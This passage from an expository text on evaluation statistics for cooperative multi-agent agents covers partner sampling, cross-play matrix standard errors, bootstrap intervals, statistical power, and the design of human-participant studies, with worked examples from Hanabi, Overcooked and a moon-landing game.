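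With $\sigma = 30$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $\delta = 5$, the answer is about 113 rounds, or 226 games in total. With separate draws, each candidate needs about 565 games, for a total of 1,130. The gain depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between the candidates' scores | Paired rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 565 |
| 0.5 | 283 |
| 0.8 | 113 |
| 0.9 | 57 |

The correlation can be negative. In the kitchen with onion and plate specialists, one inflexible candidate did well with exactly the partners that made the other fail. Testing both with the same partners would then make the difference between their scores vary more from round to round.

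The 113 rounds must also be independent, so each round needs a new draw of partner and task. Playing all 113 with the same four partners would mostly measure which candidate works best with those four.

Sharing partners also helps when each candidate is a learning method with several runs. With 4 partners, 5 runs and 100 games per pairing, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 15.8 points if each method has its own partners. If the methods share partners, the standard error falls to 7.1 points when each partner is equally difficult for both methods, and to 9.5 points when partner difficulty for one method has a correlation of 0.8 with difficulty for the other.

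The moon-landing study shows how much testing both agents with the same partners can narrow the interval. With the pool of partners that had human-like delays, the agent that Simmons and colleagues trained with similar partners scored 10.5 points more than one trained with a standard method. The 95% interval ran from −7.1 to +30.5, a width of about 38 points. If each agent had met its own 15 partners from such a varied pool, the interval would have been over 140 points wide.

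### Cross-play matrices look larger than they are

A cross-play matrix for ten runs has 90 scores off the diagonal, but they are not independent, because each run appears in 18 of them, nine times in each seat. If one run produced a weak agent, all 18 of its scores will be low.

Forkel and colleagues point out that much of the earlier research estimated uncertainty from the standard deviation of all entries in the matrix. The average of the entries is still correct in the long run, but its standard error is wrong because the usual calculation assumes that the entries are independent.

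They propose a simple alternative for two-player games. The evaluator splits the runs into separate pairs and plays each pair in both seat orders. The average of the two orders, $X_j$, is one observation. As no run appears in two pairs, the observations are independent, and the usual formulas for $m$ pairs work:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m X_j, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{j=1}^m (X_j-\hat\mu)^2}{m(m-1)}}$$

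For larger teams, each observation needs a fresh run in every seat, and the evaluator averages over all seatings. Ten observations take 20 runs in a two-player game and 50 in a five-player game.

The cost in precision depends on why the runs differ. Suppose a pair's score is a baseline plus the strengths of its two runs plus a term for how well they fit together. If strength has variance $v_A$ and fit has variance $v_I$, ten runs give these variances for the average:

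$$\text{Full matrix: } \frac{4v_A}{10} + \frac{2v_I}{90} \qquad\qquad \text{Separate pairs: } \frac{4v_A}{10} + \frac{2v_I}{10}$$

Pairing each run only once estimates strength as well as the full matrix does, because both use the same ten runs. But it measures fit from five pairs instead of 45.

The next table compares two cases with ten runs. In the first, the standard deviation across runs is 2 points for strength and 1 point for fit. The second is the matching game, where half the runs settle on A and half on B, so only fit affects the score.

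| Standard error | Runs differ mostly in strength | Matching game |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix, wrongly treating entries as independent | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Full matrix, correct | 1.27 | 0.07 |
| Each run in one pair | 1.34 | 0.22 |

In the first case, the separate pairs are almost as precise as the full matrix, and the usual calculation understates the error by a factor of more than four. In the matching game, using separate pairs triples the standard error. This is a serious loss of precision, since cross-play tests exist largely to find incompatible conventions.

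An evaluator can avoid this loss by keeping the average of the full matrix and changing only the estimate of its error. One standard method, the jackknife, removes one run at a time, along with its row and column, and measures how much the average changes. It tends to make the confidence interval too wide.

### Four runs of Hanabi

In Hanabi, playing games takes far less time than training agents. Forkel and colleagues can play 5,000 games in about a quarter of a second, but one training run takes more than 40 hours on a graphics processor for two players and more than 100 hours for five. Fifty training runs for five players would take over 5,000 hours.

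Partly for this reason, their main Hanabi results use the old calculation, with four runs for games of two to four players and five runs for five-player games. In the two-player game, their method averaged 24.45 points in cross-play (reported standard error 0.02), against an earlier record of 24.30 (standard error 0.01). They conclude that the improvement appears statistically significant.

This conclusion is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. When four runs differ only in strength, the old calculation gives a standard error about 3.3 times too small. If the standard errors of both results are too small by this factor, the lead of 0.15 points is about two standard errors instead of nearly seven. A second type of neural network averaged 24.46 over four separate runs, so the lead is less likely to be due to luck.

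They also took a sensible precaution against picking a setting that had scored well only by luck. They tried ten settings of the bonus for random choices, with four training runs each, then did four new runs with the best setting for the final result.

Their graphs of how scores change with this bonus do use each run in only one pair. They use 48 runs per setting in Overcooked and 16 in Yokai, but only four in Hanabi, which makes two independent pairs. A 95% interval from two observations must extend 12.7 standard errors on each side, so the Hanabi error bands give little information about the true uncertainty.

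The number of runs needed depends on the method as well as the game. With a small bonus, the same algorithm averaged 24.51 (standard error 0.02) in two-player self-play but 15.45 (standard error 1.89) in cross-play. Four runs were enough to show that separately trained agents had incompatible conventions, but too few to estimate precisely how much this lowered their scores.

### When some runs fail

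Wolski and colleagues used the separate-pair method to compare implementations of Other-Play in Yokai. They trained eight runs per implementation because the scores tended to fall into separate groups. Each run took up to nine hours. In one implementation, three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest.

Such groups are easy to miss with few runs. If 3/8 of all runs are weak, four runs have a 15% chance of including no weak one, and eight runs have a 2% chance. If only one run in ten is weak, eight runs have a 43% chance of including none, and it takes 29 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample without weak runs also has a small spread, so its standard error will be small and won't show that any were missed. Even if three of eight runs are weak, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 9% to 76%.

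The expected share of pairings that include a weak run is the same in a full matrix as in separate pairs, although Wolski and colleagues argue that the three weak runs would take part in a disproportionate number of pairings in a full matrix. With eight runs, 18 of the 28 pairs in a full matrix include a weak run, or 64%. With four separate pairs drawn at random, the share is 50% if two weak runs are paired together and 75% otherwise, which also averages 64%. The advantage of separate pairs is that they give a valid standard error.

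Their interval for scores across implementations is probably too narrow, because it seems to treat pairs that share a run as independent. Scores within an implementation came from 44 separate pairs, four for each of 11 implementations. For scores across implementations, each run played once with every other implementation, which makes 440 pairs but puts every run in ten of them. The interval for scores across implementations is about three times narrower than the one for scores within them, close to the $\sqrt{10}$ expected if all 440 pairs were independent.

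### Intervals for known partners and for new ones

Many benchmarks use a fixed suite of partners. If the question is how well a method does with exactly these partners, their selection adds no sampling error, and the term $v_P/P$ disappears from the formula. In the example with 4 partners, 5 runs and 100 games per pairing, the standard error falls from 11.2 to 5.0 without any new games. But the interval then applies only to these four partners, and another laboratory using four different partners could get a very different score.

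*JaxAHT* reports intervals of this kind, calculated with the rliable software package from five training runs per method. It uses the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the results. It stratifies the bootstrap by partner, so every new sample contains every partner and only the training runs vary.

Stratified resampling normally draws the runs separately for each partner. This is fine when each score comes from a different run, but in *JaxAHT* the agent from each run plays with every partner in the suite, and a strong agent will tend to score high with all of them. Separate draws remove this correlation, so they average out differences between runs that would remain if the experiment were repeated.

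With the variances from the example and a suite of 20 partners, five runs should give a standard error of 4.6 points. A bootstrap that draws each score separately would give only 1.4. An evaluator can avoid this underestimate by drawing whole runs, keeping each run's scores with all the partners together. Even then, with only five runs, the bootstrap standard error is about 11% too small.

Adding training runs can take little extra time in simple tasks. On a small foraging grid, training ten LIAM agents at once in *JaxAHT* takes about one and a half times as long as training one.

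A claim about new partners requires resampling the partners as well. Simmons and colleagues did this for their moon-landing game. They trained each method ten times and played 40 games with every combination of a run and a partner, for a total of 96,000 games. The calculation for one method and one pool has four steps:

1. Average the 40 games for each pairing, which gives a table of 10 runs by 15 partners.
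2. Draw ten runs at random, allowing repeats, and 15 partners in the same way.
3. Average the scores in the table where the chosen runs and partners meet.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

Resampling single games instead would have made the intervals several times too narrow, because 40 games between the same two agents are repeated measurements of one pairing. Drawing different partners for each run in step 2 would also be wrong, because it would average out the luck of the partner draw over ten runs and make that part of the standard error about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times too small.

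Comparisons between two methods used the same draw of partners for both, so that partner difficulty cancelled out. Comparisons of one method's scores with familiar and unfamiliar kinds of partner used the same draw of runs for both.

All the games started from the same 20 random seeds, so these intervals don't account for other starting conditions. They also don't account for kinds of partner that no pool contains, because the resampling only draws partners from within each pool. For predicting results with a new kind of partner, the number of kinds matters more than the number of partners, and this study had only four kinds.

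### What recent studies could detect

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors ($1.96 + 0.84$). With 16 trials per agent, the RecBayes pursuit tests on the larger grid could therefore reliably detect only differences of about 73 steps or more between two agents whose results varied as much as those of the original teams.

Some newer studies report enough data to make the same calculation. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, an agent that sorts partners into types and updates its guess about the current partner as they play. The study tested TALENTS in a more demanding version of Overcooked with 12 partners it hadn't played with before, and compared it with an earlier method called GAMMA.

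| Comparison | Reported difference | Difference the study could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and colleagues: training with human-like partners or with a standard population | −4.5 | 10 |
| Simmons and colleagues: training with human-like partners or learning together with one partner | 27.5 | 31 |
| Yang and colleagues: their method or the runner-up, open kitchen | 83.5 | 45 |
| Yang and colleagues: their method or the runner-up, divided kitchen | 1.4 | 28 |
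| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*: TALENTS or GAMMA, open kitchen | 93.7 | 252 |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*: TALENTS or GAMMA, ring kitchen | 201.2 | 98 |
| Wolski and colleagues: same or different implementation | 0.04 | 0.4 |

The last column is only a guide. Except for the moon-landing results, it assumes the two averages are independent. Sharing partners can make a study more sensitive than the column shows, while treating repeated games as independent would make it less sensitive. The two TALENTS comparisons are for agents trained with one particular population of partners.

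TALENTS, Yang and colleagues' method, came first in all four of their kitchens, though it nearly tied in the divided kitchen. It clearly led GAMMA in the ring kitchen, but its 94-point lead in the open kitchen was about as large as the standard error.

A study can also find a difference that it had less than an 80% chance of finding, as with the 27.5 points in the second row. The 95% interval runs from 8.7 to 52.7, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the advantage very uncertain. When a study with low power finds a difference, it tends to overestimate the size, because smaller estimates wouldn't have been significant.

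Comparing more methods also produces more false alarms. Seven methods form 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on TALENTS, used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With this correction for three comparisons, the earlier example would need about 151 paired rounds instead of 113.

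Evaluators can also use a pilot to work out how many games they need. Simmons and colleagues needed to decide during training whether a newer version of an agent was better than the last. They played 100 fixed games with a selection of agents at every stage, then checked how many of these games it took to detect typical improvements. Fifty were enough, so they used 50 from then on. This number suits comparisons between two versions of one agent with the same partner, but evaluators can't use it to decide how many partners the final test needs.

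### Tests with people

In a test with people, each participant is a partner, so $P$ is the number of participants. Longer sessions give a better measure of how well the agent does with each participant, but a claim about people in general requires more participants.

Participants also differ widely in skill. In a pilot by Simmons and colleagues, 20 people played the moon-landing game alone, and the standard deviation of their average scores was 211 points. If 100 people were split into four groups, each playing with a different agent, skill differences alone would give the difference between two agents a standard error of about 60 points. Most studies therefore have everyone play with every agent, so that a person's general skill cancels out of the comparison.

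The TALENTS developers recruited 119 people online. Each played in only one of three kitchens, for three four-minute rounds: one with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with an agent trained directly on a population of partners. After every round, they rated their workload and their trust in the agent, among other things. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly more than teams with either of the other agents. Li and colleagues describe the same participants and test results, so the two papers count as one study.

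The researchers excluded inactive players from the scores, and excluded ratings by people who failed attention checks. The number of people left can be calculated from the published degrees of freedom. For three agents and three kitchens, the usual analysis has $2(N-3)$ degrees of freedom for error, where $N$ is the number of people. The reported values are 166 for the scores and 122 for the ratings, which correspond to 86 and 64 people. So more than a quarter of the participants are missing from the scores and nearly half from the ratings. Excluding inactive players could also bias the result if some people stopped playing because their partner was frustrating.

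Yang and colleagues had 66 people play with three agents in random order, and Simmons and colleagues plan a study with 100. These sample sizes can reliably detect the following differences between two agents:

| Study | People | Detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| TALENTS, team score | 86 | 0.30 |
| TALENTS, ratings | 64 | 0.35 |
| Yang and colleagues | 66 | 0.34 |
| Simmons and colleagues (planned) | 100 | 0.28 |

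With 86 people, a study can reliably detect an average difference between two agents of 0.30 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is that of each person's score difference between the agents. If that standard deviation is 100 points, the smallest detectable difference is 30 points. A single kitchen in the TALENTS study has about 29 people, which raises the smallest detectable difference to 0.52 standard deviations, or 52 points in this example. The study is therefore much better at showing which agent was best overall than which was best in each kitchen.

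These figures are for evaluating individual trained agents. Comparing the learning methods behind them requires people to play with agents from several training runs of each method. The planned study that Simmons and colleagues described in October 2026, which already has ethical approval, will use ten runs of each of four methods. The agent from each run will play with exactly ten of the 100 participants. Each participant will play 20 games alone, then 20 with each of four agents, one per method, in random order, and then 20 more alone. The games should take about 20 minutes in total.

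They will analyse the scores with a mixed-effects model, which separates lasting differences between methods from the luck of which people and runs took part:

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_j + u_i + v_{j,k_i} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is participant $i$'s average score with method $j$, $\beta_0$ is the baseline, and $\beta_j$ is how much better or worse method $j$ is than the reference method. The term $u_i$ is the participant's skill, and $v_{j,k_i}$ is how much the run that this participant played with differs from the average for its method. The term $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else.

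To see what the design can achieve, suppose the runs of a method have a standard deviation of 20 points and the leftover term has one of 60. The difference between two methods then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 20^2}{10} + \frac{2\times 60^2}{100}} = 12.3,$$

so the study could reliably detect about 35 points. Doubling the participants would lower the standard error to 10.8, but without more runs it could never fall below 8.9.

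Simmons and colleagues will consider their hypothesis supported only if their method beats all three others. Requiring all three wins removes the need for a Bonferroni correction but makes success less likely. If each comparison had an 80% chance of succeeding and the three were independent, the chance of all three succeeding would be only 51%. The real chance would probably be somewhat higher because all three comparisons involve the same method.

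The pilot players tended to land either consistently or hardly ever, much as the training runs in Yokai fell into separate groups. If the 100 participants show the same pattern, the researchers plan to model two levels of skill instead of a single bell curve. They will also analyse successful and failed landings separately, because an agent could raise the average by improving good landings or by making crashes less damaging.
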